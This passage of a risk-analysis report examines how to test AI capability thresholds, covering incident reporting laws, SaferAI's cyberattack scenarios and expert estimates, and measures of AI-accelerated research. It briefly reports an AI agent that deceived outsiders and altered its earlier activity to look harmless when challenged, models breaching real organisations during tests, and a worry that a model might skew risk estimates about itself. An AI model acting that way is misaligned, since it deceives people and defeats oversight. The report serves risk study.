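Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Outsiders cannot calculate a rate from this without knowing how many comparable runs there were. Three breaches in 300 runs would be 1%, while three in 30,000 would be 0.01%. A raw count can also make a careful developer look dangerous, because developers that run more tests or search their records more thoroughly tend to disclose more incidents.

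### No tested model of how harm follows

The 8% is the rate of unsanctioned action, but severe harm would have required several more things to go wrong. To score the attempt on the software project the way the NRC scores a reactor fault, an analyst would need the probabilities that a maintainer accepts the code, that many people install it before anyone notices, that it works as intended, and that the damage becomes severe.

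NRC's analysts can estimate such steps because plants regularly test their pumps and generators, report failures and have known designs. Many of the failure rates that Minarick and Kukielka calculated from the operating record also agreed with the Reactor Safety Study to within a factor of ten. Nobody has comparable failure rates for the people who review code in public software projects. AISI judges that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, but it gives no probability.

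Small disagreements would multiply. If two analysts differed by a factor of three on each of the four steps, always in the same direction, their final scores would differ by a factor of 81. One could score the event at 10^-3 and call it a significant precursor, while the other scored it at about 10^-5.

Unlike a stuck valve in a nuclear plant, an AI agent can respond to the barriers in its way. The agent in AISI's most serious case kept trying new approaches, and when someone publicly challenged its code, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. A risk model that treats each barrier as a separate chance of stopping the agent could therefore underestimate the danger.

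The nuclear programme also began with crude models, so this is not a conclusive reason to wait. Its first standard diagrams covered four kinds of disturbance for each of two reactor designs. By 1994 it had 75 models of individual plants. Unexpected events helped to reveal gaps in the early models. Minogue, for example, thought the Rancho Seco event arguably belonged to a class of accident that those models had not covered. Sattison nevertheless lists mature risk assessment among the things a precursor programme needs. Ziosi and colleagues describe early attempts to adapt nuclear and aviation methods to frontier AI, but they consider the use of established risk methods in that field still limited.

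Ranking AI near misses would be a more realistic start than estimating a rate of catastrophe. Judges could compare pairs of incidents and decide which came closer to severe harm, given the barriers that remained. People testing a threshold could then check whether it flags the models behind the highest-ranked incidents. Researchers could also measure some of the missing probabilities, for instance by testing how often reviewers at consenting projects notice harmless code that imitates an attack.

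### What the reporting laws will supply

The nuclear programme depended on compulsory reporting. Plants must tell the NRC about every failure of a safety function, and the NRC keeps inspectors at each site who would notice an omission. Sattison describes compliance as "virtually absolute".

California's SB 53 requires AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Most categories of incident involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has already caused harm. One category can include near misses. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It excludes deception during a test designed to produce that behaviour.

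The EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office. It defines a serious incident by its consequences: death or serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights.

On a plain reading, neither law would have required a report on AISI's ten runs. AISI isn't a developer, the agents deceived outsiders rather than their developers, and AISI found no harm. The laws will probably produce reports of serious cases and a few near misses, which would help testers look for dangerous models that a threshold missed. These reports will not show how often such events happen, because neither law appears to require developers to report how many comparable runs ended without incident.

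Outsiders may not see much of the file either. From 2027 the California office must publish an anonymised summary each year, but the incident reports are exempt from public-records requests. If a summary omits the model's name or test results, outsiders cannot check whether a threshold should have flagged the model. Evaluators could fill part of this gap by voluntarily publishing each incident with the number of runs, the models, the safeguards they had switched off and how they searched the records.

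## Constructed attack scenarios and expert estimates

Testers who lack real incidents can construct scenarios and apply a threshold to them as they would to past cases. Constructed scenarios have no recorded outcomes, so testers have to rely on expert estimates instead. Nuclear regulators already do this where they lack data. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an early attempt to do the same for AI, notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting judgements, to estimate the risks of power plants.

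### Nine invented cyberattacks

The most detailed published set of scenarios comes from SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes a six-step method. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to nine cyberattacks.

The first step is to define an attacker, a target and a method. RAND's scale ranks attackers from OC1 (amateurs) to OC5 (the best-equipped state hackers). The possible combinations give about 560 scenarios. The team dropped those that were unrealistic, rare or nearly identical to others, and kept nine.

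| Attacker | Target | Method |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Businesses with money or valuable data | Phishing emails and payment fraud |
| OC2 | The same | Bought passwords, then data theft and extortion |
| OC2 | The same | Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals |
| OC3 | The same | Flooding a service with traffic |
| OC3 | Small business | Ransomware |
| OC3 | Large business | Ransomware |
| OC4 | Small infrastructure facility | Sabotage of industrial controls |
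| OC4 | Large infrastructure facility | Sabotage of industrial controls |
| OC5 | Targets of interest to a state | Espionage with malware that keeps changing its form |

The two ransomware scenarios differ only in the size of the victim, as do the two sabotage scenarios. The team wanted to see whether AI lets the same attackers attack bigger targets.

In the second step, the team splits each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. It then splits the chance of success into stages, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 attacker objectives. In the third step, the team estimates what each factor would be without AI. In the fourth, it chooses benchmarks that indicate how capable a model is. In the fifth, experts estimate how each factor would change if attackers had a model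 that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. The last step combines these estimates into a yearly harm in dollars.

Suppose 200 gangs each make 50 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $100,000. The yearly harm is $50 million. A model that raised each of these four factors by 20% would double the harm, since 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 is about 2.07. A threshold based on a single factor, such as the chance of success, could therefore miss such a model.

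### Required stages and alternative routes

A model's help with one part of an attack can matter a great deal if that part is required, but hardly at all if it is one of several possible routes.

In an invented ransomware attack, a gang can get in by tricking an employee, which works 30% of the time, or through an unpatched server, which works 20% of the time, and it can try both. Both fail 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%, of the time, so the gang gets in 44% of the time. It must then spread through the network and encrypt the files, and each of these stages succeeds half the time if the earlier stages succeeded. The whole attack therefore succeeds in 0.44 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 11%, of attempts. The table shows what happens if a model doubles one of these probabilities.

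| What the model doubles | Chance that the attack succeeds | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11% | – |
| Tricking an employee, 30% to 60% | 17% | 1.5 times |
| Using the server, 20% to 40% | 14.5% | 1.3 times |
| Spreading through the network, 50% to 100% | 22% | 2 times |

The probabilities of required stages multiply, so doubling one of them doubles the attack's overall chance of success. Doubling the chance that one of two alternative routes works has a smaller effect, because some of the extra successes come in attempts where the other route would have worked anyway. If the gang could try only one route, perhaps because a failed attempt would alert the victim, its chance of entry would be the chance that the chosen route works. Murray and colleagues model all three patterns. A threshold that triggers on "meaningful help with a stage of an attack" would not distinguish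 between the rows of the table.

A model can also underestimate an attacker's chance of success. Anterola and colleagues warn, in their biological model, that this happens when acquiring an agent is treated as a single, very difficult stage even though attackers have several ways to obtain one.

Multiplying the probabilities of each stage gives the right answer only if each one is estimated given that the earlier stages succeeded. If half of all gangs are skilled and succeed at each of three stages 90% of the time, while the other half succeed 10% of the time, the average at each stage is 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 12.5%. The true figure is 36.5%, because the gangs that pass the first stage are mostly the skilled ones. AI models probably behave similarly, since a model that writes good malware tends to be good at hiding it too. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman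 and colleagues, 2026), which is based on a workshop with 22 experts, notes that most current risk models nonetheless assume independence. Dropping that assumption takes a lot of work, because ten factors have 45 pairs that could be related.

### Who made the estimates

For its estimates of the world without AI, the SaferAI team used figures from police, government agencies, security companies and the press, and had one expert review each scenario. It also tested one of these reviewers by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities it sent him, along with the reasons given for them, and he objected to all three. Threshold testers could copy this clever check, but with only three falsified figures, his miss rate could still be as high as 63% (the 95% upper bound). Testers should also count a reviewer's objections to the genuine figures, because someone who objected to everything would have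 caught all three too.

Estimating the effect of AI was harder. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts covered only one scenario, ransomware against a small business, but each still had to make about 50 estimates, for ten factors at five levels of AI capability. The levels came from Cybench, a benchmark of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a benchmark that uses real software flaws that companies had paid people to find.

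The experts followed a procedure called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". For each factor, an expert gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and a level of confidence that the truth lay within the range. Having people set their own confidence level is meant to make them less overconfident. Experienced forecasters then led a discussion of the disagreements, and the experts privately gave a second set of estimates.

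For the other eight scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented cybersecurity experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. The ransomware scenario had both human and model estimates, so the two can be compared. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. Such errors compound when factors are multiplied, so two factors that are each 70% too low give a product that is 91% too low. The human panel's estimate of how much AI increases the total risk was in places more than ten times the model's.

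Nobody knows whether the model's estimates are too low or the nine experts' estimates are too high. Jackson and colleagues also worry about circularity, because an AI model is estimating the danger of systems like itself. A future model that recognised the purpose of the questions might skew its answers.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimates imply that the AI of late 2025 increased the harm. They imply a decrease for state espionage and for ransomware against large businesses. The simulated experts argued that AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers and sometimes mislead them. But Murray and colleagues also identify a statistical cause. To turn a range into an average for a quantity, they use the formula

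average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

Suppose the baseline for yearly attacks is most likely 100 but could be anywhere from 10 to 1,000, which gives an average of 235. The simulated expert then estimates that AI raises the most likely number to 120, with a narrower range of 80 to 200. The average drops to 127, so the calculation shows attacks falling by almost half even though the expert believes they will increase.

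An answer key based on these results would list espionage as a case that should not trigger a threshold, partly because of how the ranges were averaged. Some real-world evidence also weighs against that classification. A month before the study appeared, Anthropic disclosed that the state-sponsored group GTG-1002 had used Claude for most of the tactical work in an espionage campaign, although the group may not belong in the top class of attackers.

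The estimates are also becoming outdated. The study's highest capability level is a model that can solve every benchmark task. By July 2026 the best models solved about 93% of Cybench, so Anterola and colleagues rejected it as an indicator. The team behind the nine scenarios advises against using its exact numbers for decisions, but hopes that publishing them will show experts precisely where they disagree.

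### Questions with known answers

The SaferAI team gave all nine experts equal weight. One expert gave the same estimate for a factor at every level of AI capability, and another gave an estimate with AI that was a third of the baseline without it. These look more like mistakes, though the experts may have meant them.

Risk analysts in other fields often use a method developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, which gives more weight to experts who have shown that they can judge their own uncertainty. Along with the real questions, the organisers ask the experts questions from the same field whose answers are already known to the organisers. Suppose each expert gives ten ranges and claims to be 90% sure of each. Nine of expert A's ranges contain the right answer, but only four of expert B's do. If B's claim of 90% were accurate, a score of four or fewer would occur only about once in 7,000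 such tests. Cooke's method also rewards narrow ranges, because anyone can be right by giving very wide ones.

The weights given to experts' estimates can decide whether a threshold triggers. If expert A thinks an attack with AI has a 10% chance of success and expert B thinks 40%, the equally weighted estimate is 25%. With nine times as much weight on A, it is 13%. A 20% threshold would trigger in the first case but not the second.

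In AI, it is hard to find suitable questions for testing experts. An expert who knows last year's ransomware figures may still be poor at guessing what a new model adds. The closest match would be questions about the unpublished results of AI-assistance trials. For instance, organisers could have asked biologists to predict the outcome of the trial with 153 novices before its publication in February 2026. Murray and colleagues hope to do something similar by registering their own predictions before the results of cyber trials are published. Each trial would provide only a few questions, so reliable weights for the experts would take years to build up.

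### A harm estimate of $68 billion

Anterola and colleagues also multiply attempts, success and damage to estimate how much harm a model would add worldwide. They start from an outside estimate that cybercrime without AI costs about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. In their central calculation, giving the public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year, or about 14%.

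The most common attacks (phishing, payment fraud by email and off-the-shelf malware) account for about $49.65 billion of this. The central figure does not account for defenders' use of AI against these attacks. If defensive AI cancelled half of the extra harm from them, the total would be about $43 billion. If it cancelled all of that harm, about $18 billion would remain, from more skilled attackers.

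Apart from the $500 billion, the inputs are largely the authors' own assumptions, as they acknowledge. They chose the figures for each type of attack to make the baseline add up to $500 billion, so the large share of common attacks is a modelling choice rather than a finding.

The claim they defend most firmly is that public access would add more than $1 billion a year. They take the $1 billion figure from the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53. Their results are proportional to the baseline, so anyone can check how far the claim holds. The bottom row of the table below uses as its baseline the losses victims reported to the FBI in 2024, which is certainly too low for the whole world.

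| Yearly cybercrime without AI | Added harm, no AI defence | Added harm, common attacks fully cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $136 billion | $36.5 billion |
| $500 billion | $67.9 billion | $18.3 billion |
| $100 billion | $13.6 billion | $3.7 billion |
| $16.6 billion | $2.3 billion | $0.6 billion |

The claim fails only in the last cell. It would hold even if the assumed effect of AI were greatly overestimated, because that effect would have to be 68 times too high to bring the central figure down to $1 billion.

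But it holds up so easily because $1 billion is a very low bar. It is 0.2% of the central baseline, and any popular technology that made cybercrime slightly easier would pass it. SB 53 also counts the damage from a single incident, while most of the $67.9 billion comes from many small ones. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and treat the figure only as a rough reference. Nearly every useful model would meet a threshold of "adds $1 billion a year", so it would do little to help a developer identify which ones need stronger safeguards.

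Their conclusion about restricted access depends much more on the inputs. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, vetting, monitoring and other controls would have to cut effective exposure to 1.5% of what public access would create. The limit is 0.7% with the $1 trillion baseline and 7% with the $100 billion baseline. Anterola and colleagues write that measurements of how well such controls work are scattered among standards bodies, certification laboratories and security reports, and that some may not be public. Until someone collects these measurements, a developer could defend either the conclusion that restricted access keeps the added harm below $1 billion or the conclusion that it does not.

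### Company thresholds against three scenarios

Scenarios can expose gaps in a threshold's wording even without reliable numbers. The table applies three companies' cyber thresholds, as Jackson and colleagues listed them in January 2026, to three cases loosely modelled on the SaferAI set. The verdicts follow the literal wording, and other readers could dispute some of them.

| Invented case | Amazon | Microsoft, High | Meta |
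|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs use a model to write phishing emails, and their takings triple | Does not trigger | Probably does not trigger | Only if the model runs the whole scam |
| A gang uses a model to attack twice as many small businesses through known flaws | Does not trigger | Unclear | Does not trigger |
| An expert group uses a model to find a new flaw and shut down a large power station | Only if a moderately skilled attacker could do the same | Only if a low- to medium-skilled attacker could do the same | Only if the model works automatically and the flaw is in popular software |

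Amazon's threshold requires discovering new, valuable vulnerabilities, which neither of the first two attacks needs. Microsoft's threshold covers "highly disruptive or destructive" attacks, and it is unclear whether a large number of small ransomware attacks counts. Meta has separate thresholds for break-ins, newly found flaws and fraud, each with its own short scenario. The break-in scenario involves a fully patched network, so it does not cover victims with known flaws.

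None of the three clearly covers the phishing case, although attacks of that kind account for most of the harm in Anterola and colleagues' estimate. That is a miss if the thresholds are meant to limit the total harm from many small attacks, but not if they are meant only to prevent single catastrophes. Missing the power station case is harder to excuse. Microsoft's Critical level could cover it, because it includes experts who use novel strategies against hardened targets, but Amazon's list has no comparable level.

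### Walk-throughs, EU scenarios and tabletop exercises

The first draft of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, used two invented cases, one about persuasion and one about cybersecurity, to show who would review a warning and who would decide how to respond. Such examples can reveal that a procedure is too slow or that nobody has the authority to act. They don't test where the threshold should be, because each example specifies the risk level that the model has reached or will reach.

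Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must develop scenarios for each systemic risk they identify, and then model how the harm would come about. The risks the Code names are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber offence, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. According to Jackson and colleagues, the Code requires "state of the art" modelling without defining it, and experts have not agreed on what the state of the art is. Companies could also use these scenarios to test their thresholds if the set included cases that should not trigger a threshold, but the Code does not appear to require such cases.

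In a tabletop exercise, participants play out an invented crisis and make the decisions they would face in a real one. There seems to be no public account of such an exercise leading a developer to change a capability threshold, though companies may well hold these exercises privately.

The nearest documented example is a threshold that was revised after being applied to existing models. Anterola and colleagues recount that in April 2026 Anthropic acknowledged in its Opus 4.7 system card that many models already met its higher biological threshold if read literally. Anthropic said it would probably revise the text, and did so in May. It found this false alarm by checking the wording against cases whose right answer it thought it knew, and it was the only judge of those cases.

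### Who writes the scenarios

A company that writes both a threshold and the scenarios for testing it will tend to produce scenarios that the threshold handles well, even if it acts in good faith. For example, someone who thinks of cyber danger as the discovery of new flaws will write a threshold about new flaws and then imagine attacks that use them.

The SaferAI set shows that selection can limit a test even when its authors have no threshold to defend. The team kept only scenarios in which it expected AI to make a noticeable difference. That makes sense for studying risk, but it leaves the set without harmless cases, so a threshold that triggered on everything would get a perfect score. Murray and colleagues also say that their selection favours attacks that were common in the past. They argue that new kinds of attack are probably a small part of the risk over the next 12 months, which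 is reasonable for a one-year forecast. But a threshold may have to last longer, and its wording is most likely to fail on new kinds of attack.

The most direct way to keep a company from tailoring scenarios to its own threshold is to have outsiders write them. The outsiders should know what harm the threshold is meant to prevent but not how it is worded. The company should also publish how many scenarios it rejected and why, since otherwise it could commission 50 and keep only the 20 that suit it.

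Borderline cases are more informative than extreme ones, because any sensible threshold will trigger for a model that shuts down a national power grid by itself. Testers can produce borderline cases by keeping the attacker and target fixed and increasing the model's contribution in small steps. In the ransomware scenario, the model might first explain a known flaw, then write code that exploits it, then choose the victims, and finally run the whole attack. Judges mark the step at which safeguards should begin, and the testers compare it with the step at which the threshold triggers. Borderline cases are easier to write when the threshold contains numbers. One threshold from the AI company Magic describes a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing and has a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure. Testers can write one case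 just inside those limits and one just outside, and ask whether the judges see any real difference in danger.

The harmless cases need the same care. In one, a model might help staff find and repair flaws in the hospital's network where they work. In another, it might triple the number of phishing emails while ordinary spam filters stop all the extra ones. If either case triggers the threshold, the threshold is measuring activity rather than danger.

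The statistics used earlier for past cases don't apply to invented ones, because invented cases are not a sample of anything. Catching all of them therefore sets no upper bound on the miss rate. Jackson and colleagues report a similar concern from their workshop, where participants thought that current risk models may give only a lower bound on total risk because so many scenarios are missing. Setting a threshold requires something closer to the worst case. Invented cases can still show where a threshold's wording goes wrong, and one convincing case is enough to do this.

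Expert time is another constraint. Estimating one scenario with the SaferAI method took up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and cyberattacks. Judges in a threshold test have an easier task, because they only need to decide whether a case calls for stronger safeguards. When time is limited, using more scenarios from more authors would probably reveal more than refining the estimates for a few.

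## Thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research

Some developers also set thresholds for AI that helps to build better AI. Such a model might not harm anyone directly, but faster progress would leave less time to prepare for the hacking or biological abilities of later models. Testers can use years of past benchmark scores to check when a draft rule would have triggered, so they don't have to invent attacks for these thresholds.

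### From a junior researcher's job to the pace of progress

Anthropic's earlier threshold was the ability to "fully automate" the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. This became hard to check as models improved. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the model already scored close to the maximum on its automated research tests, so a high score no longer showed whether a model could replace a researcher or only assist one well. Anthropic also asked heavy users how much the model increased their productivity. The median answer was a twofold gain, and the mean was more than threefold.

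In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that a similar staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up. METR also thought Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. For example, if a model did 80% of a researcher's work almost instantly, the researcher could finish a week's work in a day, even though the model had not fully automated the job.

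By April 2026, Anthropic had a threshold for the pace of AI progress, which Anterola and colleagues quote from version 3.2 of its policy. For the threshold to be met, Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate they would without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automated research, rather than more staff or chips, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

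Anthropic defines a doubled rate as two years of normal progress in one year. If better algorithms and more chips together multiply effective computing power by 9 in a normal year, a year at the doubled rate multiplies it by 81, not 18. Anthropic also points out that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

Anthropic has also changed the baseline. Up to version 3.0 of its policy, it compared progress with the period from 2018 to 2024. The July 2026 policy uses the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much to AI research, according to the summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026).

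### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a common floor

The table compares the versions that Anterola and colleagues quote, along with the minimum threshold they propose for all companies.

| Threshold | Required pace | Compared with | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Twice as fast | Progress without significant AI help | One year |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Five times as fast | Equivalent progress in 2024 | "Several months" |
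| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Substantially accelerating" | "Historical rates" | Not stated |
| Proposed floor, July 2026 | At least five times as fast | A company's own trend over a fixed period | At least three months |

OpenAI's text describes its Critical level and gives the example of a model generation, such as the step from o1 to o3, that takes only four weeks. OpenAI's lower level, High, covers a model that helps as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer. Google DeepMind's wording gives no number, so raters have as much room to disagree as they do with the biological thresholds.

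Anterola and colleagues argue that the Anthropic and OpenAI thresholds require the same amount of extra progress. A year at twice the normal pace puts a company 12 months ahead of its trend, since (2 − 1) × 12 = 12. Three months at five times the normal pace puts it equally far ahead, since (5 − 1) × 3 = 12. They chose the fivefold version for the floor because only a more capable model would trigger it, so every company should be able to accept it.

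But the floor would never trigger for a company that settled at twice its old pace. After three years, the company would be three years ahead of its trend, but its ratio would still be two. A rule based on extra progress, such as 12 months ahead of trend within any period of up to a year, would catch both the long doubling and the short burst.

The equivalence also assumes that progress in 2024 was as fast as the average for 2018 to 2024. If 2024 was faster, OpenAI's threshold requires more extra progress than Anthropic's older one did.

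To apply the floor, evaluators take a company's newest leading model and compare it with an earlier leading model released at least three months before. The pace is

(newer score − older score) / (time between releases),

and the model crosses if this is at least five times the baseline pace. Anterola and colleagues tested the rule on Claude Mythos Preview, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Their baseline was the 16-point gain over the 357 days between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or 16.4 points a year. The first two rows below are their results. The third applies the same formula to their figures with an earlier starting point.

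| Starting model | Gain to Mythos Preview | Days | Points a year | Multiple of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 9 | 61 | 53.9 | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 16 | 134 | 43.6 | 2.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 23 | 407 | 20.6 | 1.3 |

Mythos Preview stays below five in every row. With Opus 4.5 as the starting point, it would have needed a score of 175 instead of 161 to reach five. A doubling rule is much more sensitive to the starting point. Anthropic's leading score rose only seven points in the nine months before Opus 4.5, so a calculation that starts at Opus 4.5 excludes that slow period and counts only the faster growth that followed.

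Measurement error also matters more over short periods, and Anterola and colleagues read these scores off a chart. If each score could be wrong by three points, the gain between two models could be wrong by six. Doubling the baseline pace would add only about five points to the gain over four months, but 16 over a full year. This is a good reason to require that a doubling be sustained.

A company could also lower its measured pace by delaying a release. Anterola and colleagues would therefore prefer to use the date a model becomes available inside the company, which may require an outside audit.

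### The doubling rule on past data

Epoch AI's index follows the best public model from any company. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which used data up to December 2025, Epoch AI reported that the top score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, just short of double the earlier pace. The pace has since stayed at roughly 14 to 16 points a year.

METR tracks a different measure, the time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Horizons grow exponentially, so if the pace of progress doubles, the horizon doubles in half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR gave a doubling time of 88.6 days since 2024, 130.8 days since 2023 and 196.5 days for the whole series since 2019.

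The third record comes from inside Anthropic, where METR examined internal data and interviewed staff between August and October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, measured on Anthropic's version of the index.

| Record | Recent period | Compared with | Ratio | Doubled? |
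|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's index | April 2024 to December 2025 | Before April 2024 | 1.9 | No, narrowly |
| Epoch's index | August 2025 to September 2026 | After April 2024 | 1.1 | No |
| Epoch's index | August 2025 to September 2026 | Before April 2024 | 2.0 | On the line |
| METR's time horizon | Since 2024 | Since 2019 | 2.2 | Yes |
| METR's time horizon | Since 2024 | Since 2023 | 1.5 | No |
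| Anthropic's index | Since October 2025 | Before October 2025 | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) | Uncertain |

The second and third rows use the same recent models, from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, but their results differ because the baseline is about 15 points a year in one and about 8 in the other. Results based on METR's time horizons also depend on the baseline. A company that wanted to avoid triggering the rule could choose 2023 as its starting point, while a critic could choose 2019 to argue that the rule had been triggered.

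The METR periods also overlap, so both ratios understate the change. Suppose progress runs at 10 points a year for three years and then at 20 for one. The pace has doubled, but it is only 1.6 times the four-year average, because the fast year raises that average. A clean test would compare the period since 2024 with only the years before it.

In March 2026 METR fixed an error and lowered its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling. At the pace estimated in January, the horizon doubled about eight times in 2024 and 2025, so the correction should change the ratios only slightly. Anyone using the ratios for a real decision would still need to refit the trends.

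Epoch's index shows no new acceleration in 2026, while Anthropic's shows a near doubling. Both could be right, since Epoch's index covers public models and METR also had scores for models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October. A rule that uses only public scores would detect an acceleration inside a company only after its models came out, or not at all if they never did.

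Neither index measures everything researchers do. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that its estimate could be too high because Anthropic's index covers tasks that are easy to check, and because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. The estimate could be too low if automating more research tasks accelerates progress further. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

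### Fixed, rolling and dual baselines

Developers have to choose between a fixed and a moving baseline for the pace of progress, as they already do for biological uplift. The table applies one of each to an invented series. The fixed baseline is the pace of the first two years, and the moving baseline is the average pace over the two years before each test.

| Year | Points gained | Ratio to fixed baseline | Ratio to rolling baseline |
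|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 20 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 25 | 2.5 | 1.1 |

Progress was 10 points in each of years 1 and 2. By year 5 it was two and a half times as fast as at the start, but the rolling ratio never reached 2. This is the same effect as risk creep, and it is why Anterola and colleagues require a fixed period. If the pace had instead jumped from 10 to 25 in a single year, the rolling ratio would have reached 2.5 and then fallen to 1.0 within two years. A developer following the rolling ratio could then remove its safeguards while progress was still as fast as when it added them.

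A fixed baseline also has drawbacks. As with biological uplift, the rule keeps triggering once progress has passed the threshold, and it does not show whether the pace is still rising. Old and new models become harder to compare as the benchmarks they share become too easy for the newer ones. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the Mythos Preview system card, notes that most benchmarks were already too easy for that model, which made its score less certain.

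Developers could use both ratios. The fixed ratio would determine whether safeguards apply, and the rolling ratio would prompt a new assessment whenever progress sped up again. In year 6 of the invented series, the fixed ratio would keep the safeguards in place while the rolling ratio showed that the acceleration had stopped. No developer appears to have adopted this approach.

Choosing a fixed period still requires judgement. Anthropic's July policy uses the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, which normally makes the threshold harder to reach than an average would. On Epoch's index, doubling the pace from before April 2024 would mean gaining about 16 points a year, and doubling the later pace would mean gaining about 30. The choice between them depends on when AI began to contribute much, which reasonable people could place anywhere from 2024 to late 2025. The policy would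 be easier to test if it named a baseline in points per year, or at least gave the baseline period's dates.

The measured acceleration also depends on the date that divides the baseline from the recent period. If analysts choose that date because the curve seems to bend there, they will tend to find a larger acceleration than if they had fixed the date in advance.

### Whether AI caused the acceleration

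A speed-up in AI progress doesn't show that AI caused it. Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of progress and found strong evidence that three of them had sped up, including its own index and METR's time horizon. For those three, two separate straight lines generally predicted the data better than a single one. Epoch AI attributes the change mainly to reasoning models.

Reasoning models came from a new way of training. A doubling rule with no condition about the cause would have come very close to triggering on that change, even though there's little sign that AI was doing much of the research at the time. Whether triggering would have been a false alarm depends on the rule's purpose. Anterola and colleagues argue that rapid progress may justify stronger safeguards whatever its cause, because it gives defenders less time. The cause matters more for predicting what happens next.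 If AI is responsible, better models could speed up work on their successors, whereas a one-off change in method might raise the pace only once.

Mythos Preview was a similar case. Anthropic acknowledged that its index had bent upwards but attributed this to advances by human researchers. Mythos Preview was also reportedly larger than the Opus models, so part of its lead may have come from size. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.7, released later the same month, put that model about one point above the old trend, compared with nearly six for Mythos Preview. Checking the next few models helps distinguish an acceleration from one unusually strong model.

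Anterola and colleagues suggest checking the cause of an acceleration by seeing whether scores on AI research tasks are also rising unusually fast, and whether the company has suddenly increased the computing power it uses for training and experiments. In Anthropic's case, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025.

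AI's share of the speedup can decide whether the threshold has been crossed. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the baseline. At that share, the total would have to reach 2.25 for AI alone to double the pace. Under the April policy, AI only has to account for a substantial part of a doubling, so a total of 2.0 would be enough. A developer that reports on "AI-attributable" acceleration should state whether it means a doubling by AI alone or a doubling to which AI contributed substantially.

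Evidence about individual researchers can't settle the question either. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. A METR researcher, giving his own view, calculates that if the new code is as good as the old, coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's effective output (Kwa, 2026).

Research also needs chips for experiments, so doubling researchers' output may not double the pace of progress. If the pace grew with the square root of output, doubling output would raise the pace by only 41%, and doubling the pace would take four times the output. In informal polls, which METR considered very weak evidence, Anthropic's staff said they were around 12 times as productive with the company's best internal model as without AI. Under the same assumption, progress would be 3.5 times as fast, far more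 than METR's central estimate. Staff may have overestimated their gains, or faster individual work may speed up the whole company less than the square root implies.

An experiment would be better than a trend or a poll because it would measure what AI adds more directly. A company could randomly withhold its newest model from some research projects for a few weeks and have people who don't know which projects had it judge the results. The company would lose time, and the experiment would miss gains that build up over months.

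### Anthropic's verdicts from July to November 2026

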